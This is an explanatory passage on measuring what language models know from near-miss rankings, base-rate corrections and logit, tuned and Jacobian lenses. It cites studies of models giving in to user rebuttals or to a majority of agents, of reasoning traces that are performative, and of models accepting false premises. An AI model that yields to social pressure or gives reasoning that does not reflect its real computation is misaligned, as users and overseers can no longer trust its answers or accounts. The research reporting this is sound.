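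The theorem doesn't predict which words will rise or how often one of them will be a correct answer. The jester example shows that output vectors can produce a misleading second place, but not how often this happens with factual questions. The effect is also hard to separate from knowledge of types, since words that fit the same questions tend to have similar vectors.

### Short lists

A high rank means little when there are few candidates. Inoshita's letter-based classifier had the right answer in its top three in 64% of cases when choosing among 99 nationalities, 87% among 14 regions and 95% among six continent-level groups. A random order would achieve 3%, 21% and 50%, so the highest score also owes the most to the small number of candidates.

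Even when a model ranks its whole vocabulary, there can be few plausible answers. Once the model has identified that a question asks for a country, a few hundred tokens are candidates for the top places, and a Spanish-sounding name in the question may narrow these to about twenty. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) reports a 2021 proposal by Dufter and colleagues that picking the right answer from candidates of one type works much like searching for the word most similar to the subject. Such a search would often rank the right answer highly even if the model had not stored the fact.

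*Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared several measures of knowledge with human assessments on 410 facts. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Checking whether the answer ranked first gave 0.17 and checking whether it was in the top ten gave 0.08, neither reliably different from zero. A score that compares the answer's probability with its probability when the subject or relation is left open reached 0.43. This suggests that much of the useful information is obscured unless the score accounts for the answer's base rate, meaning how probable it is regardless of the particular fact.

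### Is an educated guess a kind of knowledge?

One reply to the base-rate objection is that guessing well also takes knowledge. Inoshita makes this case for GPT-4.1-mini, which put the right nationality first for 76% of names, by attributing its success to "world knowledge". The model learned from text that "-ovich" is a Slavic ending, just as it learned that Paris is the capital of France. Saynova and colleagues take the stricter view that a model must do more than guess to have "bona fide knowledge" of a fact.

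Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different claims. If the claim is that the model has learned something relevant to the question, the alternative is that it orders the vocabulary randomly, and a near miss can be thousands of times more likely under the first hypothesis than under the second. The reply is a good defense of this claim. It also supports using the ranking as a shortlist, since someone who can check five nationalities benefits as much from a good guess as from a remembered fact.

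A model that infers an answer from a clue in the question may still know that answer, if the clue is enough to determine it. Poerner and colleagues removed 81% of the questions about manufacturers because the answer was part of the product's name, as with the Fiat Multipla. A person who works out from the name that Fiat makes this car would ordinarily count as knowing it.

Most clues are weaker than that, and in those cases the reply doesn't show that the model stores the fact. GPT-4.1-mini gave "French" as the nationality of Francis Zé, who is Cameroonian. Cameroon is partly French-speaking, so the same general knowledge could have placed "Cameroonian" second without any information about Zé.

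The reply also gives no reason to think that better prompting would bring out the right answer. On the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues observed, the model has learned which degree subjects exist but not who studied them. Each subject is correct for about one person in 100, so no prompt can raise the model's accuracy above about 1% unless it supplies the missing information.

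## How can the base rate be measured and corrected for?

The base rate varies between question sets, so researchers have to estimate it for each one. Some methods replace the right answer with a wrong one, while others remove part of the question or compare the model with one that wasn't trained on the fact. Multiple choice is the easiest case because researchers can calculate the rate from the number of options.

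### Shuffled answers

In a shuffled-answer control, a researcher compares the model's top-k list for each question with the gold answer to a different question of the same type. For example, the researcher would look for "Salem", the capital of Oregon, in the list for the capital of Washington. Any match must come from something other than knowledge of the fact, such as the type of answer, its popularity or a loose matching rule. The share of questions with a match, B, estimates the base rate.

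Suppose that the gold answer is always in the top k when the model knows the fact, and is there at rate B when it doesn't. If s is the share of facts the model knows, then:

Hits@k = s + (1 − s) × B

s = (Hits@k − B) / (1 − B)

Tao and colleagues reported a Hits@5 of 48.3% and a Hits@100 of 90.5% for Llama-3-8B on popular DBpedia entities. If shuffled answers had matched 20% of the time at k = 5 and 85% at k = 100 (both invented figures), s would be 35% at k = 5 and 37% at k = 100. The two very different scores would then indicate about the same amount of knowledge. At large k, the estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the shuffled rate. If that rate were 88% instead of 85% at k = 100, s would fall from 37% to 21%.

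The control takes little computation because it reuses rankings the researcher already has. But it gives a rate for the whole test and can't identify which hits were lucky. It also corrects too little when questions contain clues. If a Spanish-sounding name raises Argentina's rank, swapping in the answer for someone with a Polish name breaks the link between clue and answer, so the formula counts a guess from the name as knowledge. Swapping answers only among people with Spanish-sounding names would fix this, but it leaves fewer questions to use and more pairs that happen to share an answer.

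*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple choice by pairing each question with the options from another. A model that uses the question should then fall to chance accuracy. Passing this check shows that a model uses the question, but not that it knows the answer. The study also scored each option by how closely its internal vector in the language model Qwen3-8B matched the question's. With no training on the task, this similarity measure was right 34% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It would presumably pass the check too, since it depends on the question.

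Dong and colleagues ran a harsher test on GPT-2 XL by choosing wrong answers that the model tends to favor. They removed the subject from sentences such as "[X]'s birthplace is [Y]", recorded the model's top five answers, and substituted these for the true ones. The false answers were in the model's top ten 64% of the time. Judging by the reported figures, the true answers were there only 17% of the time, so a top-ten rule would count far more false facts than true ones as known. This is close to a worst case, because the false answers were chosen for being ones the model favors. When only the top-ranked answer counted, the share of false facts accepted fell to 3.8%, but the share of true facts accepted was no higher.

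### Dividing by a prior

Another approach is to ask how much the question raised the probability of an answer. Holtzman and colleagues call their version domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. Without the logarithm, which doesn't affect the order, the score is:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | domain premise)

The domain premise is a short text that indicates what kind of answer should follow but leaves out the specifics. For "The bar closed because", it is "because". Holtzman and colleagues designed the score to correct for probability being split among different wordings of the same answer, but its denominator also estimates how likely the model would be to give an answer without the question.

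The next table uses the middle column of the Washington example, with invented probabilities for a version of the question that doesn't name the state.

| Answer | Full question | State left out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 62% | 10% | 6.2 |
| Olympia | 28% | 2% | 14 |
| Tacoma | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |
| Spokane | 3% | 0.1% | 30 |

Dividing by the prior moves Olympia above Seattle, whose high probability came partly from its fame. But it also puts Spokane first because Spokane's prior is tiny, and small priors are hard to estimate. If that prior were 0.3% instead of 0.1%, Spokane's ratio would be 10 and Olympia would rank first. All four ratios are well above 1 because the word "Washington" raises the probability of every city in the state. The score therefore corrects for how common an answer is, but not for clues in the prompt.

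Results on real tests were mixed. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, dividing by the prior raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on ARC-Easy, a school science test, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues also report scores for the prior alone, which come from choosing the answer with the highest prior without reading the question. This was right only 10.6% of the time on OpenBookQA, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, and 36.2% of the time on ARC-Easy. This suggests that dividing by the prior removed a misleading influence on OpenBookQA and a helpful one on ARC-Easy. HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, fits the same pattern. The prior alone scored 43.5%, and the correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

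A fall in accuracy isn't necessarily a fault if the aim is to measure knowledge, because some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. But it is a reason not to treat the corrected ranking as the model's "real" answer. The choice of premise also matters. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* notes that an earlier version, which used a generic "Answer:" as the premise for every task, helped on only 5 of 17 datasets.

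### KaRR

The score from Dong and colleagues that agreed best with human ratings, the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio or KaRR, uses two priors. One leaves out the relation (what the question asks about the subject) and the other leaves out the subject. For a subject s, a relation r and an answer o:

KaRR_r = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)

KaRR_s = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)

KaRR = √(KaRR_r × KaRR_s)

For Olympia, P(o | s) is its probability after sentences about Washington State in general, and P(o | r) is its probability as the capital of an unspecified place. Each term sums the probabilities of the answer's different names and covers several phrasings of the sentence.

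Suppose that Olympia has a probability of 28% given the full question, 2% given only "Washington" and 0.1% given only "capital". The ratios are 14 and 280, and KaRR is about 63. If Tacoma's probabilities are 5%, 3% and 0.05%, its ratios are 1.7 and 100, and KaRR is about 13. Tacoma scores lower because asking for the capital raises its probability only from 3% to 5% once "Washington" is given. KaRR therefore adjusts for clues in the question, which dividing by a single prior does not do.

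The adjustment is incomplete, though, because a large value of one ratio can offset a small value of the other. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known when KaRR exceeds 22. If KaRR_s is 500 and KaRR_r is 1, the score is 22.4, and the fact passes even though the relation made no difference. A model that merely associates Olympia with Washington could pass this way, so reporting the two ratios separately is safer.

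To validate KaRR, Dong and colleagues had three people write 4,140 prompts about the 410 facts, and three others judge whether GPT-2 XL's replies showed knowledge of each fact. Averaging the answer's plain probability over several prompts gave a correlation of 0.32 with these ratings, compared with KaRR's 0.43, so some of KaRR's closer agreement comes from using many phrasings. KaRR also flagged 95% of the facts that the raters judged the model not to know consistently, but a method that called every fact unknown would flag 100%.

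The false-fact test is stronger evidence. KaRR accepted 1.9% of the false facts and, by the same calculation as before, about 17% of the true ones. The top-ten rule accepted about the same share of true facts but 33 times as many false ones.

Neither result establishes what a near miss means. The raters judged the text GPT-2 XL produced, so their ratings measure whether the model answers reliably. A fact the model stores but never outputs would count as unknown. KaRR also requires token probabilities, and the human comparison covers only GPT-2 XL, released in 2019.

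### Exposure

If a researcher chooses a fact at random and puts it into the training data, the base rate follows from the size of the list it came from. Carlini and colleagues used this in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) to test whether models memorise private information such as card numbers. They planted a random sequence in the training text, then ranked it by the model's probability among all the sequences they could have planted. Their measure is exposure, where N is the number of possible sequences:

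exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

For a four-digit code, N is 10,000. If the planted code ranks fifth, its exposure is 13.3 − 2.3 = 11 bits. A model that had learned nothing about the code would rank it fifth or better in 5 of 10,000 cases, or 0.05%. In general, such a model has about a 2⁻ˣ chance of reaching x bits, so exposure converts directly into a base rate.

Measuring near misses in bits makes them comparable across lists of different lengths. Second place among 10,000 codes is worth 12.3 bits, and a guesser would do at least that well 0.02% of the time. Second place among the 100 degree subjects that Zucchet and colleagues assigned to their invented people is worth 5.6 bits, and a guesser would do at least that well 2% of the time. Among 24 equally likely countries, second place is worth 3.6 bits, and the guesser's chance rises to about 8%.

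These figures rest on the assumption that all the candidate answers are about equally likely, which is rarely true of real facts. With a list of 200 countries, a model that ranked the United States first for everyone's birthplace would score 7.6 bits of exposure on every American. The score also depends on who draws up the list. Adding 200 places that every model ranks below the correct answer raises that answer's exposure by one bit, although the models are unchanged. Exposure is therefore best kept for invented facts, or for real ones that roughly meet the assumption.

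### A model that never saw the fact

The most direct way to find out how a model would rank an answer it had never learned is to train one without the fact. Research on counterfactual memorisation does this by training many models on different random samples of the same data. For each item x, it compares the models that saw x with those that did not:

memorisation(x) = average score on x with x in training − average score on x without it

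Each model can be scored on whether the gold answer is in its top five. With 20 models, ten of which saw a text stating that Olympia is the capital of Washington, Olympia might be in the top five for nine of those ten and for six of the others. The base rate would then be 60%, and the text would account for 30 percentage points. The models that didn't see the text have learned the same general patterns, so they can use name clues, popular answers and similar words just as well. No other correction in this section accounts for all three at once.

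Retraining a model without the fact is expensive, and few organisations can afford to train a large model even twice for this purpose. Well-known facts are also hard to remove from the training data. Thousands of documents mention that Olympia is the capital of Washington, and others imply it by placing the state legislature there. A model trained after an attempt to remove such a fact may still have learned it, which would make the base rate look too high. A smaller or older model is a cheap substitute, but it also guesses less well, so the base rate would come out too low.

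Using invented facts avoids the problem of removing real ones from the training data. Zucchet and colleagues kept 16,000 invented people out of training, which provides a comparison group within a single model. For real facts, questions about events after the training data ends could provide a similar comparison group, if they are as easy to guess as questions about earlier events.

### Second choices

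Multiple-choice questions give an exact base rate without extra training. If a question has K options and the first choice is wrong, the correct answer is one of the remaining K − 1, so a blind second choice is right with probability 1/(K − 1), or one-third with four options. A guesser's preference for certain options doesn't change the average, as long as each option is correct equally often. For a language model, the second choice can be the option with the second-highest probability.

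Psychologists used this test long before language models existed. *Contrast discrimination* (Solomon, 2007) describes a 1961 experiment by Swets, Tanner and Birdsall in which observers said which of four time intervals contained a faint visual target, then gave a second choice. On one theory, people either detect a signal or don't, so after an error the second choice is a guess among the other three intervals and should be right one-third of the time. On the rival theory, evidence varies in strength. Random noise in another interval sometimes exceeds the signal, but the interval with the signal still tends to feel stronger than the rest. The second choices beat chance, so the observers had perceived more than their wrong first answers showed.

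*A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory* (Perez, Donoso and Medina, 2010) found the same for touch. Five people each had 200 attempts to tell which of three intervals contained a vibration on the fingertip. They were wrong 223 times, and their second choice was right in 150 of those cases, or 67%, against a chance rate of 50%. With weaker vibrations, the table of results implies 386 correct second choices after 709 errors, or 54%. The total used in the paper's statistical test for these weaker vibrations, 536 out of 932, appears to include the 223 errors from the stronger ones.

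Other results are less clear. When Solomon repeated the visual experiment, two of three observers gave results like those from 1961, but the third (Solomon himself) did no better on second choices for faint targets than the all-or-nothing theory predicts. In *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, Yellott and Curnow (1967) showed four students a grid of 16 letters for a few thousandths of a second and asked which of S, T or U it contained. Second choices were right 51% to 54% of the time, which Yellott and Curnow judged to be chance after analyzing each student's results separately. But all four students were above 50%, and over their roughly 2,400 errors combined, the excess is larger than luck would usually produce, so the effect may have been small rather than absent.

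Yellott and Curnow also discuss an earlier experiment in which people tried to read briefly shown words. Later choices beat chance there, possibly because people had recognised some of the letters and could rule out words that didn't contain them. Elimination of this kind is the main weakness of the second-choice test. If a guesser can rule out m wrong options, a second choice after an error is right with probability:

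1 / (K − 1 − m)

With four options, a model that guesses wrong first has a 33% chance of picking the right answer second. Ruling out one wrong option beforehand raises that chance to 50%, and ruling out two raises it to 100%. For example, a model might be asked for the capital of Washington State and given the options Seattle, Olympia, Paris and Nairobi. If it knows only which cities are in the state, it will choose between Seattle and Olympia at random. Whenever it wrongly picks Seattle, its second choice is Olympia, so it would have a perfect second-choice score without any information about which city is the capital.

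The test therefore needs wrong options that are as plausible as the right one to a model that doesn't know the fact. Four Washington cities of similar size would be better than a mix of cities and continents. Even then, a rate above 1/(K − 1) shows only that the model has some information favoring the correct answer. A rate far below 1/(K − 1) can also be informative, because a model needs information to avoid the right answer consistently.

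### Second responses from language models

Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, measured something like a second choice in OpenAI's models. They asked for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp, gave three options, and treated the one for a rolling hollow ball as correct. They then started new conversations containing an answer attributed to the model and a user's objection arguing for a different option. They ran all six combinations of answer and objection ten times on each of 17 model configurations.

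Chance accuracy here is one-third, even for models that often started from a wrong answer. Because the combinations are balanced, a model that always sticks to the planted answer or always accepts the objection is right a third of the time. GPT-4.1-nano never chose the correct option when asked directly, but chose it in 35% of its second responses, and the other two options in 33% and 32%. The balanced combinations alone would produce this rise from 0% to 35%.

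All 17 configurations scored between 35% and 100% on second responses. The clearest gain came from GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting, which rose from 0% to 67%, twice the chance rate. This doesn't show that the model ranked the right answer second from the start. The planted answers and objections contained arguments, and models that had at first considered only a sliding ball began to discuss rolling once the conversation mentioned it. They may simply have recognised a better argument. A true second-choice test would use the model's own wrong answer and give the model no new information.

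Even without arguments, asking again can change the ranking. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, studied Laya, a small network that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. When they kept the question the same and varied the number of options, each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of the right option against a given wrong one by between 1.3 and 7.9. So if the first choice is removed and the model is asked again, the option that had ranked second may not win. In two of their four sets of questions, accuracy was also 6 to 8 percentage points higher when the right option came first in the list than when it came last. These amounts may not hold elsewhere, since Laya is only one system and was tested on synthetic messages, but a second-choice test should keep the list fixed and average over several orders.

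### Which correction suits which question

| Kind of question | Suitable correction | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Many open questions with one type of answer, such as birthplaces | Shuffled answers | A small k, and swaps between questions with similar clues |
| A single fact about a named subject | KaRR, with both ratios reported | Token probabilities and several phrasings |
| Multiple choice with options of uneven length or popularity | Domain-conditional mutual information | A check of how well the prior does alone |
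| Multiple choice with equally plausible options | Second choices | A fixed list in several random orders |
| Randomly chosen facts planted in training | Exposure | A complete list of equally likely alternatives |
| Facts that can be left out of training | Reference models | The budget to train models with and without the fact |

The question about Washington's capital belongs in the first two rows. A reference model is ruled out because someone studying a finished model can't remove the fact from its training, and exposure is ruled out because the cities of Washington are not equally likely answers. Shuffling answers among state capitals would show how often any capital reaches the top five, but the model might still have only linked Olympia with Washington. KaRR_r addresses that possibility most directly. If Olympia ranks just as highly when the question asks for the state's largest port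 or its oldest university, its second place on the capital question is weak evidence that the model knows which city is the capital.

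## What do rankings at intermediate layers show?

A correct answer that ranks second at the output may have ranked first earlier in the network. Suppose a 30-layer model answers "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington State, but "Olympia" leads a ranking read from layer 20. The model may have retrieved the right capital before later layers overrode it. Whether the ranking supports this explanation depends on what a ranking at layer 20 measures and how often "Olympia" would lead at some layer in a model that doesn't know the capital.

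### The logit lens

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, keep a long list of numbers for each token they read. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and its contents at a given layer the hidden state, h. Each layer reads the hidden state, computes an update F and adds it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which holds the tokens' output vectors. This gives the logits.

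The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same final steps early. A researcher takes the hidden state at some layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, normalises it, multiplies it by W and sorts the tokens by their logits:

logit lens(hₗ) = W · norm(hₗ)

The method needs no training. It gives the ranking the model would produce if all the remaining layers added nothing.

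The table gives a worked example using an invented model whose hidden state has two numbers. The output vectors are (1, 1) for Seattle, (0.5, 2) for Olympia and (1, 0.2) for Tacoma. Normalisation divides the state by its root mean square.

| Layer | Hidden state | After normalisation | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | 1.98 | 2.69 | 1.07 |
| 30 | (6, 2) | (1.34, 0.45) | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.43 |

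Layers 21 to 30 added a total of (3, −2), which moved Olympia from first place to second. The lens gives the same numbers whether these layers overrode a fact that the model had retrieved or continued a computation that had so far produced only a list of cities in Washington, with Olympia on top by accident.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same format as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often the one the model had just read, rather than a plausible next token. The format of the hidden states also differed more between layers that were further apart.

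Even where the logit lens gave sensible words, it favored some tokens whatever the text. To measure this bias, the researchers averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the lens gave the tokens that the model typically predicts about 16 to 32 times too little probability on average, and gave other tokens too much. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. A token that the lens favors on every text will also rank highly when it happens to be the correct answer.

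Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, first translates the hidden state into the format of the last layer. The translation is an affine map, which multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds a constant list b:

tuned lens(hₗ) = W · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Each layer has its own A and b. Training adjusts them to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Its training uses only the model's own outputs, so it has no labelled answers that could teach it facts the model lacks.

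The same training target makes it harder to find answers that the model drops. If layer 20 holds signs of both Olympia and Seattle, and the model is going to say "Seattle", training rewards a map that brings out Seattle. If a correct answer leads in the tuned lens and later falls, it led despite this pressure, but the absence of a correct answer is only weak evidence that the layer holds no sign of it.

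Researchers at Anthropic observed the problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). On prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final output instead of that step, and they found it less useful than the plain logit lens. They proposed a third method, the Jacobian lens, which replaces A with a matrix J that estimates how a small change at layer l affects the final hidden state, at the same token or a later one:

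Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts. The ranking lists the words that a hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, 42 reached it about eight layers later (on a scale of 100), and the answer, 49, reached it only in the final layers. Training a lens to match the output does little to make it show 21 or 42.

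### Correct answers that fall in the late layers

The best-known evidence that models drop correct answers comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt's *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and asked for the label of a new text. In one condition, they switched the labels consistently, so that every positive review carried the label "negative". They used the logit lens to check at each layer whether the true label scored higher than the others.

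In the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, accuracy with true and with switched labels was similar up to layer 13, then diverged on almost every dataset. When the researchers removed the layers after layer 16, accuracy with switched labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, averaged over 14 datasets, while accuracy with true labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing later layers from the larger GPT-NeoX raised accuracy with switched labels by only 0.9 percentage points, less than the standard error.

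To find the cause, Halawi and colleagues removed different parts of GPT-J's late layers. Removing only the attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, gave 47.6%, almost the full gain, whereas removing only the other late components gave 38.0%. They then used a toy task to pick five heads that attended to the labels of similar examples. Removing those five closed 38.9% of the gap between true and switched labels on the 14 real datasets, which had played no part in choosing the heads. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five chosen heads are therefore part of the mechanism that pushed the true label down.

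It is less clear that the middle layers held information about the true label. With two labels, a model that reliably copies the wrong one scores below 50%, so a layer that performs at chance will look better than the output. The researchers tested something close to this by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a film-review task. Accuracy again fell in the late layers, even though the earlier layers now did no better than chance. Accuracy can therefore fall late even when there is no correct answer in the earlier layers to suppress. With the original words, the early layers did beat chance, which is better evidence than the late fall that they held information about the reviews.

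*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) provides a cleaner case of suppression, because the model clearly knows the answer. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The paper then used the logit lens to track the forbidden word's probability through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The probability was near zero up to layer 21. On prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the ban, and where the model obeyed, the probability peaked at around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22 at the output. The same prompts ended at 0.93 without the ban. When the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising and reached 0.86.

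Rana then tested the cause with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. Inserting the state from a run without the ban had almost no effect up to layer 17. In obedient cases, it raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 at layers 24 and 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. An effect at layer 27 is guaranteed because the state after the final layer determines the output, but the layer 26 result indicates that much of the suppression happens very late. These results show how a known answer falls in one model, but other answers with the same curve may not have been known.

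Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make that stronger claim about counting letters in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was one, two or three equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet small classifiers trained on the hidden states at the end of the word recovered the count more than 80% of the time in most layers. The researchers conclude that the models compute the right count and then suppress it.

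They used the lens to measure how much more probability the model's answer had than the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in one component of the second-to-last layer and by 9 and 8 points in two components of the last. In Llama-3.2-3B, a single component of the last layer added about 7.5 points.

But the researchers measured this gap only on questions that the model got wrong, so it had to be positive by the end. The gap would also widen in a model that had never ranked the correct count above "1" and simply defaulted to "1". A rise in "1" at the last layer would count as suppression only if the correct count had been ahead earlier, which a growing gap doesn't show. Patching gave limited support for suppression. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B worked against the correct count, by 10% to 15% on the study's scale, but Datta and colleagues note that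 patching isolates suppression less precisely than the lens does. The evidence that the model had the count comes mainly from the trained classifiers, which have their own problems.

### Thirty layers give thirty chances

Searching every layer for "Olympia" in the top five has the same drawback as a large k in Hits@k, because each extra layer is another chance of an accidental match. If that chance were 2% at each of 30 independent layers, the chance of at least one false hit would be:

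1 − (1 − 0.02)³⁰ = 45%

The next table extends the example. It assumes that the model knows 30% of the facts in the test and, generously, that a known fact always produces a hit.

| Independent chances | False hits | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a fact with a hit is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one layer, chosen beforehand) | 2% | 50 | 96% |
| 5 | 10% | 10 | 82% |
| 30 (every layer) | 45% | 2.2 | 49% |
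| 150 (every layer at five token positions) | 95% | 1.05 | 31% |

Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the residual stream and leaves most of it unchanged. Thirty layers might behave more like five independent chances for a false hit than thirty, so the false-hit rate for a full search would usually lie between 2% and 45%. The rate itself has to be measured from data.

Searching for a name through several tokens also gives it more chances to rank high. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, looks for the first token of each content word in an entity's name and records the best rank among them. An entity with three content words therefore has three chances at every layer. The study removes tokens shared by two of the entities it compares, which avoids one source of false hits, but longer names still have an advantage.

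The simplest protection is to choose the layer on one set of questions and test it on another. If the search has to cover all the layers, the shuffled-answer control should cover them too, with the same positions and cutoff. The Anthropic researchers report a different control. They told Claude models to hold a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, and counted a hit if the concept ranked first at any layer and position. Without the instruction, the hit rate was approximately zero, so searching every layer and position produced few false hits under that strict rule.

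A control also has to include questions that the model gets right. If a wrong city often leads at layer 20 before the model correctly answers "Olympia", then leading at layer 20 is weak evidence of what the model knows. Rana found a similar problem with a proposed explanation for disobedience. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes, so this alone does not explain the failures.

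### An answer or a topic?

A token can also rank high in a lens because it relates to the topic of the text, even if it isn't a candidate answer. "Olympia" might appear at a middle layer because the prompt mentions Washington and a capital, just as "Seattle" and "city" might. The Anthropic researchers found that mentioning a concept could raise it in the Jacobian lens almost as much as telling the model to concentrate on it.

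Restricting the ranking to possible answers removes irrelevant words, but it also guarantees that one answer comes first. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) used the logit lens on fake-news questions with the answers A and B, and the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word. If the model has not begun to choose between A and B at such a layer, ranking only those two will still put the correct one first half the time.

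Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, show how hard it is to separate answers from topics. They tested an Italian model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts with five kinds of misleading prompt. One kind took a falsehood for granted, for example by asking about the population of London, the capital of France. The model accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods in this form, but only one to four in each of the others. In 25 of its 29 errors, the Jacobian lens ranked the true answer's token in the top ten within a band of late layers. The token was in the top five in 20 of the errors and first in five.

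The model probably did know that Paris is the capital of France, since it corrected most of the same falsehoods when asked about them directly. But the lens result, 25 out of 29, is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because "Paris" is a likely word wherever the text mentions the capital of France. The result would be stronger evidence only if "Paris" outranked equally related words, such as "Lyon", or appeared more often than it does when a prompt mentions France for some other reason.

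### How reliable are the readings?

Recent comparisons suggest that lenses fail to detect information more often than they show information that isn't there. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model describe its contents. Across 8,864 reasoning steps, the two methods agreed in roughly 75% of cases on whether the model had settled on the correct answer. In nearly all the rest, only Patchscopes detected the correct answer. The lens alone detected it in 0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at the final ones.

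The study also reports at least 99.2% agreement between the logit lens and a tuned lens. But the tuned lens was trained on only 30 examples, so it may differ little from the logit lens. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that the model knows an answer, because all of them would detect a plausible guess equally well.

Results for the Jacobian lens vary between models. On Minerva-7B, it ranked the true token in the top ten for 25 errors, compared with 21 for the logit lens. In the four errors that account for the difference, the Jacobian lens ranked the token 8th or 9th and the logit lens ranked it 17th to 21st, so the difference depends on the top-ten cutoff. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. On the much older GPT-2, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that median ranks were about 100 times worse than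 with the logit lens. One variant seemed to succeed, but its top five tokens were all filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ever ranked first across 60 prompts. Common tokens scored well whatever the prompt, which is the bias that Belrose and colleagues had found in the logit lens.

Lens rankings can be useful even without searching them for the correct answer. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) recorded the rank and probability of the token the model produced at every layer, along with how spread out the probabilities were. A classifier trained on these features predicted whether Llama 2 13B's answers to trivia questions were right with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for always guessing the more common outcome. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 78.2% and 69.9%. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens on the three models where the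 researchers tried both. These features therefore help identify errors, but not the correct answer.

### What causal tests add

All these readings are correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a token's appearance in a lens shows at most that the information can be recovered from the hidden state, and that the model may never use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the state and see what happens to the answer.

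In one experiment in the Anthropic study, researchers gave Claude short passages in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" in its hidden states. When asked for the passage's language, Claude now said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap changed the answer only in some of these tasks, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all of them.

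A model can also use information that a lens doesn't show. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line, and when they altered those numbers, the answer changed. So the absence of "Olympia" from every layer wouldn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

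Swapping tokens can also confirm a reading of an intermediate layer. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared at intermediate layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the output from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When a swap works, the original token is unlikely to be just a word related to the topic, because the model used its replacement to compute the answer.

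Late suppression calls for a different intervention, one that removes whatever pushed the correct answer down. Davide and Collovà used ablation, which deletes one direction v (scaled to length 1) from the hidden state:

h ← h − (h · v)v

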